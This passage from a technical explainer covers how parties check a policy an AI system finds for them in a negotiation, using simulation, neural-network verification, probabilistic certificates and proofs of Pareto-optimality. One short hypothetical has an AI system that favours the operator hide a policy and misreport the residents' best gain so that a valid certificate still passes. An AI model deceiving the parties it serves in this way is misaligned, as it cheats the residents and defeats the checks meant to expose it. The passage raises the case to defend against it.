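Going from one constraint to a thousand only slightly more than doubles the number of runs. Even a city of a million people could therefore check everyone's constraint instead of a sample, although the program would still have to evaluate every constraint on every run. Cutting the error to a tenth, however, takes a hundred times as many runs.

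An error of 0.01 is also too large for strict limits. If 0.6% of runs end in a collision, the true probability could be as high as 1.6%, so the test can't confirm a 1% limit. For rare events, the parties can instead require a series of runs with no violation. If the true probability were above 0.001, the chance of 4,603 clean runs in a row would be below 1%. A limit of one in a million needs about 4.6 million clean runs, or 11.5 million for a thousand such limits.

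The parties must fix the number of runs in advance, because the bound no longer holds if they watch the estimates and stop when they like the result. To stop that way, they would need confidence sequences, which are margins of error that stay valid however long the test runs. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers these.

### Policies that are neural networks

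A simulator can run a neural network like any other policy, but proving that the network has a property for every possible input is harder. The usual method is **bound propagation**, which starts with a range for each input and calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer.

Suppose a network receives a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and outputs a speed

$$\max(0,\, x - 0.5) + \max(0,\, 0.5 - x)$$

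and a party insists that the speed never exceeds 0.6. Each term lies between 0 and 0.5, so bound propagation can only show that the speed is at most 1. But the two terms are never positive together. **Branch and bound** splits the inputs into $x \le 0.5$ and $x \ge 0.5$. One term is zero in each half, so the speed is at most 0.5, which proves the limit.

A large network may need very many splits. One benchmark in the field's annual competition turns 3-SAT logic formulas into small networks, each of which can produce a forbidden output if and only if its formula has a solution. Because 3-SAT is NP-hard, exact verification of neural networks is too.

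Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, with an average time limit of about 140 seconds. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The runner-up settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months, mostly by having Anthropic's Claude write the code.

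The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but each of its problems concerned only small changes to one image. Limits on a policy often have to hold in every state the system could be in. The benchmark with limits of this kind used networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and systems described by two to six numbers. Another benchmark, closer to a real negotiation, used networks that predict how to run an electricity grid. The tools had to bound how far the predictions could violate limits on power balance, line loads, generators and voltages.

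The number of constraints matters more in verification than in simulation, because any proof may fail to finish. Before the competition, one of the organizers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. About 5% of the runs did not finish overall, and 14% did not finish for one network. If a policy had to pass 20 checks and each had an independent 5% chance of not finishing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one party got no answer.

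Sharing work between constraints could save computation. If two parties' limits cover the same inputs, the ranges inside the network are the same, so a tool could compute them once and compare the outputs with both limits. Limits on different inputs, such as streets near a school and streets near the depot, leave less to share. The competition doesn't measure these savings because it times every pair of a network and a property separately, even in a benchmark with 186 pairs and only 45 networks. Ladner and colleagues list a batch-processing mode among their ideas for future years.

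The tools can also be wrong. The winner gave one incorrect or unsupported answer, the fourth-placed tool gave 94, and a new tool with a late bug gave 955. The organizers hope to eventually require a proof with every claim that a network has no violation, which would let others check the claim without trusting the tool.

### Certificates for a whole run

The methods above bound what a network does in one step. Whether a limit holds over a whole run also depends on how the world responds, and the checker can't examine every state if positions and speeds vary continuously. It can instead look for a function of the state that proves the limit holds.

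A **barrier certificate** marks out a region that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system never leaves once inside. A **supermartingale certificate** allows for chance. To prove that the system reaches its target without entering an unsafe state with probability at least $\rho$, it assigns each state a non-negative number $C(s)$ such that:

- $C(s)$ is at most 1 in every starting state.
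- $C(s)$ is at least $1/(1-\rho)$ in every unsafe state.
- Until the system reaches the target, or a state where $C(s)$ is at least $1/(1-\rho)$, the value falls on average by at least some fixed amount at each step.

In the proof, the value behaves like a gambler's money. A gambler who starts with £1 and never has the odds in their favour has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100. Similarly, if $\rho$ is 99%, the value must be at least 100 in any unsafe state, so the system has at most a 1% chance of reaching one.

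*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to be the certificate. A verifier checks this function on a grid of states and uses a bound on how steeply it can change to cover the states in between. Any violations become new training examples. A steep function needs a fine grid, and a guarantee of 99.9999% requires values of at least a million in unsafe states. The network therefore learns the logarithm of the function, which only has to reach about 14.

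| System | Highest probability proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Four tests with two state variables | 99.9999% | 42 to 175 seconds |
| Triple integrator, three variables | 99.9999% | 454 seconds |
| Planar robot, three variables | 99.99% | 400 seconds |
| One test with four variables | 99.99% | within 90 minutes, in 5 of 10 attempts |

More recent work has sped up some of these checks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a new method in α,β-CROWN more than halved the running time for neural Lyapunov functions, which are related certificates that prove stability.

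Badings and colleagues' learner adjusts the policy as well as the certificate, so learning a certificate for the residents can invalidate the operator's. The parties can freeze the policy and risk finding no certificate for some limits, or they can train all the certificates together. If every limit forbids certain states, they can also combine those states into one set and learn a single certificate at the strictest probability. That certificate also proves the joint claim.

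A result in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) may make certificates easier to find. Abate and colleagues break requirements about the order of events into conditions such as "if requests keep coming, deliveries keep coming", each of which needs its own certificate. They prove that, with a suitable reward, a simple subtraction turns the expected future reward, which reinforcement learning already estimates, into such a certificate. The result covers only requirements that hold with probability 1, and they have tested it only on small grid worlds.

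### When one party changes its limit

If the policy stays the same, a change by one party leaves the other parties' results valid. A party that lowers its collision limit from 1% to 0.5% may not need a new check if an earlier exact check found a probability of 0.4%. If the party writes a new requirement about the order of events, the program repeats only that party's check, with 5 million product states instead of 50 million. The parties can also reuse recorded simulation runs, unless a party designed its new limit after studying them. That party needs fresh runs, because the union bound covers only limits chosen beforehand.

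Certificates can survive some changes too. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, consider a warehouse robot that moves from one room to the next with a certified success probability of 0.88. Then a different room becomes unsafe. If $c$ is the certificate's lowest value in that room and is at least 1, the old certificate still proves a probability of

$$\min\Big(\rho,\ 1 - \frac{1}{c}\Big)$$

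In the paper's example, $c$ is about 3.3, so the guarantee falls to 0.70, but no new training is needed. If $c$ is below 1, the old certificate gives no guarantee for the changed system. Certifying from scratch took 919 seconds on average. Reusing a certificate cut this by about three orders of magnitude and gave higher guarantees on average.

If the policy fails the new limit, the parties need a new policy. That changes the Markov chain, so they have to repeat every party's check.

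### Errors in the world model

All these checks assume that the same world model is correct. If it is wrong, every party's guarantee can fail at once, and checking more constraints doesn't help.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to estimate the effect. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and a proof shows that the policy meets its specification for $n$ steps in the model. The policy should then meet it in the real world with probability at least

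$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With an error of one in a thousand per step, the proof covers at least 95% of 50-step runs but only 37% of 1,000-step runs. A vehicle that makes one decision per second takes 28,800 steps in an eight-hour day. Even at one error in a million steps, the proof would fail to cover up to 2.8% of days, though the vehicle may well behave safely on them.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, ask how accurate a model must be for a computer to find a nearly optimal policy with it. They call a policy approximately aligned if its expected social welfare, with later welfare counting for less, is within a tolerance $\ell$ of the best possible. Such a policy exists, and an algorithm can compute it, if for every state and action

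$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \hat p) < \frac{\ell^2 (1-\gamma)^4}{8\,\Delta W^2}$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution over next states and $\hat p$ is the model's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when the two distributions are identical. The discount factor is $\gamma$, and $\Delta W$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible welfare.

This condition is demanding. If the parties tolerate a loss of 10% of the range and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the divergence must be below $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$. For an event with a true probability of 50%, the model's probability would then have to be within about 0.025 percentage points of the true value. By Hoeffding's bound, estimating one such probability that precisely with 99% confidence takes about 42 million observations. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the allowed error is a hundred times smaller. The condition is sufficient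 but not necessary, so a less accurate model may still produce a good policy, though without this guarantee.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that the condition is hard to meet in practice, and propose a weaker alternative: a safeguard that blocks any action that might lead to a state from which even the best policy would do unacceptably badly. The safeguard also relies on the model to predict where actions lead. Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to monitor the relevant parts of the model while the system runs, which would give the parties a chance to stop the system when the predictions start to fail.

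## Proving that the chosen policy is Pareto-optimal or the agreed solution

Whether the chosen policy is Pareto-optimal, or is the Nash solution, depends on every alternative the parties could have chosen, whereas checking a limit involves only the chosen policy. A single better alternative would refute a claim of optimality or of being the Nash solution, but finding worse alternatives never confirms it. But when the parties accept lotteries, a short proof can rule out every better alternative at once.

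### A bound that covers every policy

The proof consists of a weight $w_i$ for each party and a number $U_t(s)$ for each state and step, which is zero after the last step. The checker tests one inequality for every state, action and step:

$$U_t(s) \ge \sum_i w_i\, r_i(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, U_{t+1}(s')$$

If all the inequalities hold, no policy has a weighted score above the value of $U_0$ in the starting state. At each step, whatever action a policy takes, its weighted reward is at most the average drop in $U$, so the rewards over a whole run can't add up to more than the starting value on average. This is also true of policies that randomize or remember the past.

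For a world with 20 states, three actions and 50 steps, the checker tests 3,000 inequalities. These inequalities cover about $10^{477}$ deterministic policies, if a policy's choices can depend on the step. Linear-programming solvers produce the numbers, which don't have to be exact, as a by-product of solving the occupancy program. If rounding makes some inequalities fail by up to one millionth, adding one millionth per remaining step to each number repairs them all and raises the bound by only 0.00005.

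For long-run averages, the proof uses a bound $g$ on the weighted reward per step and a number $h(s)$ for each state:

$$g + h(s) \ge \sum_i w_i\, r_i(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s')$$

The two-state machine, whose Nash solution gives A 1/4 and B 1/2, has a proof short enough to give in full. In state 1, serving earns A one point and leads to state 2, while waiting earns B one point. State 2 leads back to state 1. With weights of 4 for A and 2 for B, the proof consists of the values $g = 2$, $h(1) = 2$ and $h(2) = 0$.

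| Action | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| Serve in state 1 | 2 + 2 | 4 + 0 |
| Wait in state 1 | 2 + 2 | 2 + 2 |
| Return from state 2 | 2 + 0 | 0 + 2 |

The weighted rewards over $N$ steps can't exceed $2N + 2$, so no policy averages more than 2 per step.

If the parties have set limits, the proof also needs a multiplier for each limit. When B insists on at least 0.6, the Nash solution gives 0.2 to A and 0.6 to B, for a weighted score of 2 with weights of 5 and 5/3. The policy of always serving scores 2.5 with these weights, but it breaks B's limit. A multiplier of 5/6 adds a bonus of 5/6 for each point B gets, and every policy then scores 2.5. A policy that respects the limit gets at least $0.6 \times 5/6 = 0.5$ from the bonus, so its original weighted score is at most 2.

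### Certifying the three bargaining solutions

In the delivery example, only three policies need checking, because the weighted score of any lottery over them is an average of their scores. In the table, the weights multiply each side's gain for the Nash and egalitarian solutions, and each side's gain as a share of its best gain for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

| Claimed solution | Weights (operator, residents) | Fast | Balanced | Careful | Bound |
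|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, (6, 4) | 1/6, 1/4 | 1.67 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Egalitarian, (4.5, 4.5) | 1/4, 3/4 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, (6.25, 3.75) | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

For the Nash solution, each weight is one divided by that party's gain. If a policy gives the operator $x$ and the residents $y$, then by the bound $x/6 + y/4$ is at most 2, so the average of the two ratios is at most 1. The product of two non-negative numbers can't exceed the square of their average, so $xy/24$ is at most 1 and no policy has a product above 24. The same argument works for any number of parties. It is the converse of Mandal and Gan's inequality, in which the bound is derived from the Nash solution.

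The egalitarian weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the two gains. The smaller gain can't exceed that average, so no policy gives both sides more than 4.5.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky proof applies the same reasoning to each side's share of its best possible gain, so it depends on having the correct best gains, claimed here to be 10 for the operator and 6 for the residents. For each side, the parties need a policy that reaches the claimed gain and a proof that no policy exceeds it without leaving someone worse off than with no deal. Fast reaches 10 for the operator and Careful reaches 6 for the residents, and the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) prove that nothing exceeds these gains.

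Without the separate proofs, a wrong solution could pass the check. Suppose an AI system that favours the operator hides Careful and reports the residents' best gain as 4. The claimed solution becomes (7.14, 2.86), which gives each side about 71.4% of its supposed best gain. With weights of 0.714 and 0.286 on these shares, no policy scores above 0.714, not even Careful, so the main certificate is valid even though the residents have lost almost a point. They would discover the problem only by demanding a proof that they could never gain more than 4, because no such proof exists.

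### Why every weight must be positive

If a party's weight is zero, its score does not affect the bound. The bound can then prove only that a policy is *weakly* Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for every party.

In the earlier three-party example, the available gains were (2, 2, 2), (2, 6, 3) and (2, 3, 5). Weights of (1, 0, 0) prove that the smallest gain can't exceed 2, so they certify (2, 2, 2) as an egalitarian solution. But either alternative would give two parties more and nobody less, so it has a higher weighted score whenever every weight is positive. No positive weights can therefore certify (2, 2, 2).

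The lexicographic pass instead selected a lottery that gives (2, 4.2, 4.2). With weights of (1, 2, 3), this lottery scores 23, the maximum, so it is Pareto-optimal. Proving that it is also the lexicographic solution requires one more bound, which uses weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on the second and third parties to show that they can't both get more than 4.2.

In a finite model with linear limits, every Pareto-optimal policy has a certificate with positive weights, because the achievable set has flat faces. With infinitely many actions, the set can be curved, and a Pareto-optimal policy may have no certificate with positive weights. For example, if the achievable scores fill the quarter disc $x^2 + y^2 \le 1$ with $x, y \ge 0$, the point $(1, 0)$ is Pareto-optimal, but any weights that certify it must give the second party zero weight.

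### What a gap between the bound and the score proves

Even if the chosen policy doesn't quite reach the upper bound on the weighted score, the bound limits how much any party could gain without hurting another. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the bound and the policy's weighted score. Any change that hurts nobody can then give party $i$ at most $\delta / w_i$ more. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and both parties have weights of 0.5, neither can gain more than 0.2 points. If one party's weight were 0.001, its limit would be 100 points, so a very small weight is almost as uninformative as a weight of zero.

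For the egalitarian solution, the gap is the bound minus the policy's smallest gain. If the bound is 4.8 and the policy gives each side a gain of at least 4.4, its smallest gain is within 0.4 of the best possible.

For the Nash solution, suppose a solver stops early and returns (7, 3), whose product is 21. With weights of 1/7 and 1/3, Balanced has the highest score, about 2.19, compared with 2 for (7, 3). The two values of any policy, divided by 7 and 3, therefore average at most 1.095. The product of two ratios is at most the square of their average, which here is 1.20, so the best product is at most 25.2. This proves that (7, 3) reaches at least 83% of the maximum. The maximum is actually 24, so (7, 3) reaches 87.5% of it.

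Approximate certificates matter most for large models. Any $U$ that satisfies the inequalities gives a valid bound, so an analyst can use a simple formula or a neural network instead of the exact values. The hard part is then proving that the inequalities hold at every state when there are too many states to list, as with the neural certificates for safety limits.

### When the parties refuse lotteries

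A weighted bound also holds for deterministic policies, but it may be too loose to certify the right one. For example, the central hospital site doesn't maximise any weighted sum, so this kind of proof can't show that it is Pareto-optimal. The parties can compare three sites directly, but a large model has too many policies for that.

*Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs (Technical Report)* (2019) studies whether a policy without randomness or memory can meet a list of thresholds. A policy that meets them is itself the proof that one can, but when none can, there may be no short proof. In the contracts example, such a proof would have to show that no division gives both districts half the total value. This is easy for contracts worth 4, 4 and 3, because they add up to 11, and whole numbers can't divide an odd total equally. But short proofs for every case would imply that NP equals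 coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. It would mean that whenever a solution would be easy to check, the absence of a solution would also have a short proof.

Longer proofs are still possible. In *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability*, Jabs, Berg and colleagues (2025) record a solver's reasoning on problems with yes-or-no variables and several costs. Whenever the solver finds a solution, it adds a constraint that excludes every solution at least as bad on every cost. It stops when the constraints contradict each other, which shows that no solutions remain. A separate program, VeriPB, checks every step of the record.

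In the hospital example, the solver would log the three sites and then derive the contradiction. Real searches can produce very long proofs. On 300 problems with two to five objectives, recording the proof added 14% to 29% to the solving time on average. Checking the proof took 19 to 48 times as long as solving, depending on the algorithm.

### Why model checkers need checking

Even established model checkers contain errors, so the parties have reason not to simply trust one. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors and faults in outside software such as linear-programming solvers. Published algorithms can also be wrong. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) describes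 one whose pseudocode had an omission that testing could easily have missed, because it affected only one of 78 benchmark models.

An AI system that searches for policies could make errors deliberately as well as by accident. With certificates, the parties don't need to know whether an error was deliberate, because a sound checker rejects a false claim either way.

### Tools for several parties

For *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024) built a tool that produces such proofs for target probabilities and long-run averages. It relies on Farkas' lemma, a theorem that either a system of linear inequalities has a solution or some weighted combination of them is a contradiction. Applied to the parties' thresholds, the lemma gives either an occupancy measure that meets them all or weights and a value function that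 prove no policy does. These are called **Farkas certificates**.

To test a policy for Pareto-optimality, the parties can use its scores as the thresholds. The tool allows zero weights, so its certificate may prove only weak Pareto-optimality. To prove full Pareto-optimality, the parties must also require every weight to be positive.

In the worst case, the tool solves two linear programs instead of one. On models with up to 14,727 states and five objectives, solving for a certificate took less than two seconds on average for every model. Building the programs took longer, up to 72 seconds. Storm answered most of the same queries in under 0.1 seconds, but without a certificate. The tool can also find a small part of a model that is enough to show the thresholds are achievable. For one network protocol, that part contained 0.6% of the states, which people might be able to inspect by hand.

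*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to requirements about the order of events. It certifies each stage of the computation, including the division of the model into the largest regions where the system can stay forever. It also adapts Forejt and colleagues' weight-refinement method, which produces a certificate with almost no extra computation when the thresholds are impossible to meet. When the thresholds are achievable, the program needs some extra computation to find how often the policy takes each action.

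Certifying the regions added less than 25% to the running time on about 88% of 167 models, though a few runs took nearly twice as long or timed out. Certifying a whole query often took at most twice as long as answering it. The size of the certificates grows linearly with the size of the model but exponentially with the number of objectives. The exponential growth is partly because the absence of a region that satisfies several requirements at once doesn't always have a short proof, unless NP equals coNP.

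### Verified checkers and verified solvers

A checker can also have bugs. While preparing their experiments, Jabs and colleagues found errors in both VeriPB and the solver they used, which the developers then fixed. One remedy is to prove the checker correct in a proof assistant such as Isabelle/HOL. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) explains that every Isabelle theorem must pass through a small program called the kernel. A bug elsewhere in Isabelle can cause an error message, but not an invalid proof.

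Chatterjee and colleagues produced a checker in this way for **fixed-point certificates**, which prove bounds on a single probability or expected reward. The certificate assigns a number to every state, and the checker applies the Bellman update once. If no number rises, the numbers are upper bounds. Some claims also need a count of steps to the target, to rule out false answers in regions where the system can loop forever. A weighted sum of the parties' rewards is a single reward, so this checker could confirm the bound for a bargaining solution once the weights are fixed, provided that the rewards are never negative and every run ends.

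The paper's two best methods together solved and certified 396 of 447 test problems. Solving with a certificate typically took up to twice as long as solving without one in exact arithmetic, and 1.5 to 4 times as long with rounded numbers. The verified checker usually finished within 30 seconds on models with up to a million states. The checks caught bugs in the new code and many invalid certificates caused by ordinary rounding. No proof yet covers the software that reads the files or turns a PRISM description into a list of states.

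Kohlen and colleagues instead verified a solver. It computes lower and upper bounds on a probability, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. They proved it correct from the mathematical definition to low-level code. On 49 test problems with one million to 100 million states, it was as fast as unverified programs. The surrounding software is still partly unverified.

A verified solver helps parties who can run the search themselves. If someone else runs it, perhaps with an AI system that changes every month, a certificate is more useful because only the checker has to be verified. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) combines the two approaches. It verifies a planning algorithm for models described by variables instead of lists of states, but uses an unverified solver for the linear programs and a verified checker for the solver's answers.

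Certificates are also being developed for models in which part of the environment acts as an opponent. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) uses one certificate to describe many policies that all keep a system safe with a required probability. An operator could switch between these policies at runtime without a new proof. However, the certificate only guarantees that one objective meets a threshold, so it doesn't prove that a policy is a fair division between several parties.

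### When an AI system writes the proof

AI systems can now produce machine-checked proofs of very hard theorems. Fortnow reported that OpenAI's October 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was formalized in Lean and that its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a Lean proof. The proofs needed here are much easier, since the one for the Nash solution takes a few lines.

AI systems would probably be most immediately useful for building better checkers. None of the verified tools above directly checks a claim such as "this lottery is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution". An AI system could write such a checker and prove it correct, so the parties would have to trust only the proof assistant's kernel and the definitions. AI systems could also prove the inequalities for whole families of states at once. For example, a proof by induction on the number of waiting parcels could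 cover queues of every length, which no program can check one at a time. For deterministic policies, an AI system may find a short proof in a particular case, but some cases may have no short proof.

Faster proofs don't prevent errors in the inputs. Suppose an AI system prepares the formal statement for the delivery negotiation and enters the residents' disagreement score as 3 instead of 0. The Nash solution for these inputs is (4.5, 4.5), with gains of 4.5 and 1.5. Weighting the gains by 1/4.5 and 1/1.5 gives totals of 2 for Balanced and Careful and about 0.22 for Fast, so the certificate is valid. Every step of the proof is correct, but the operator gets 1.5 points less than in the true solution, (6, 4).

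An error in the world model can do the same. If the model leaves out the action that makes Careful possible, an AI system can correctly prove that Fast and Balanced are the only Pareto-optimal deterministic policies. The proof also does not establish whether the scores describe what the residents want.

The statement may not mean what the parties think it means. It might cover only policies without memory when the parties use expected welfare, or apply a limit before the draw when they wanted it to apply afterwards. Similarly, VeriPB doesn't check that a record uses the right definition of Pareto dominance throughout, and Jabs and colleagues point out that someone has to check this separately.

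The parties should therefore agree on the model, the scores and the exact statement before the search begins, and keep the definitions short enough for each side's experts to read. They can also test the definitions on small cases. For example, the formal version of the Nash rule should select (6, 4) in the delivery example and the central site in the hospital example without lotteries. The checker should reject a certificate for (7, 3) as the exact Nash solution.
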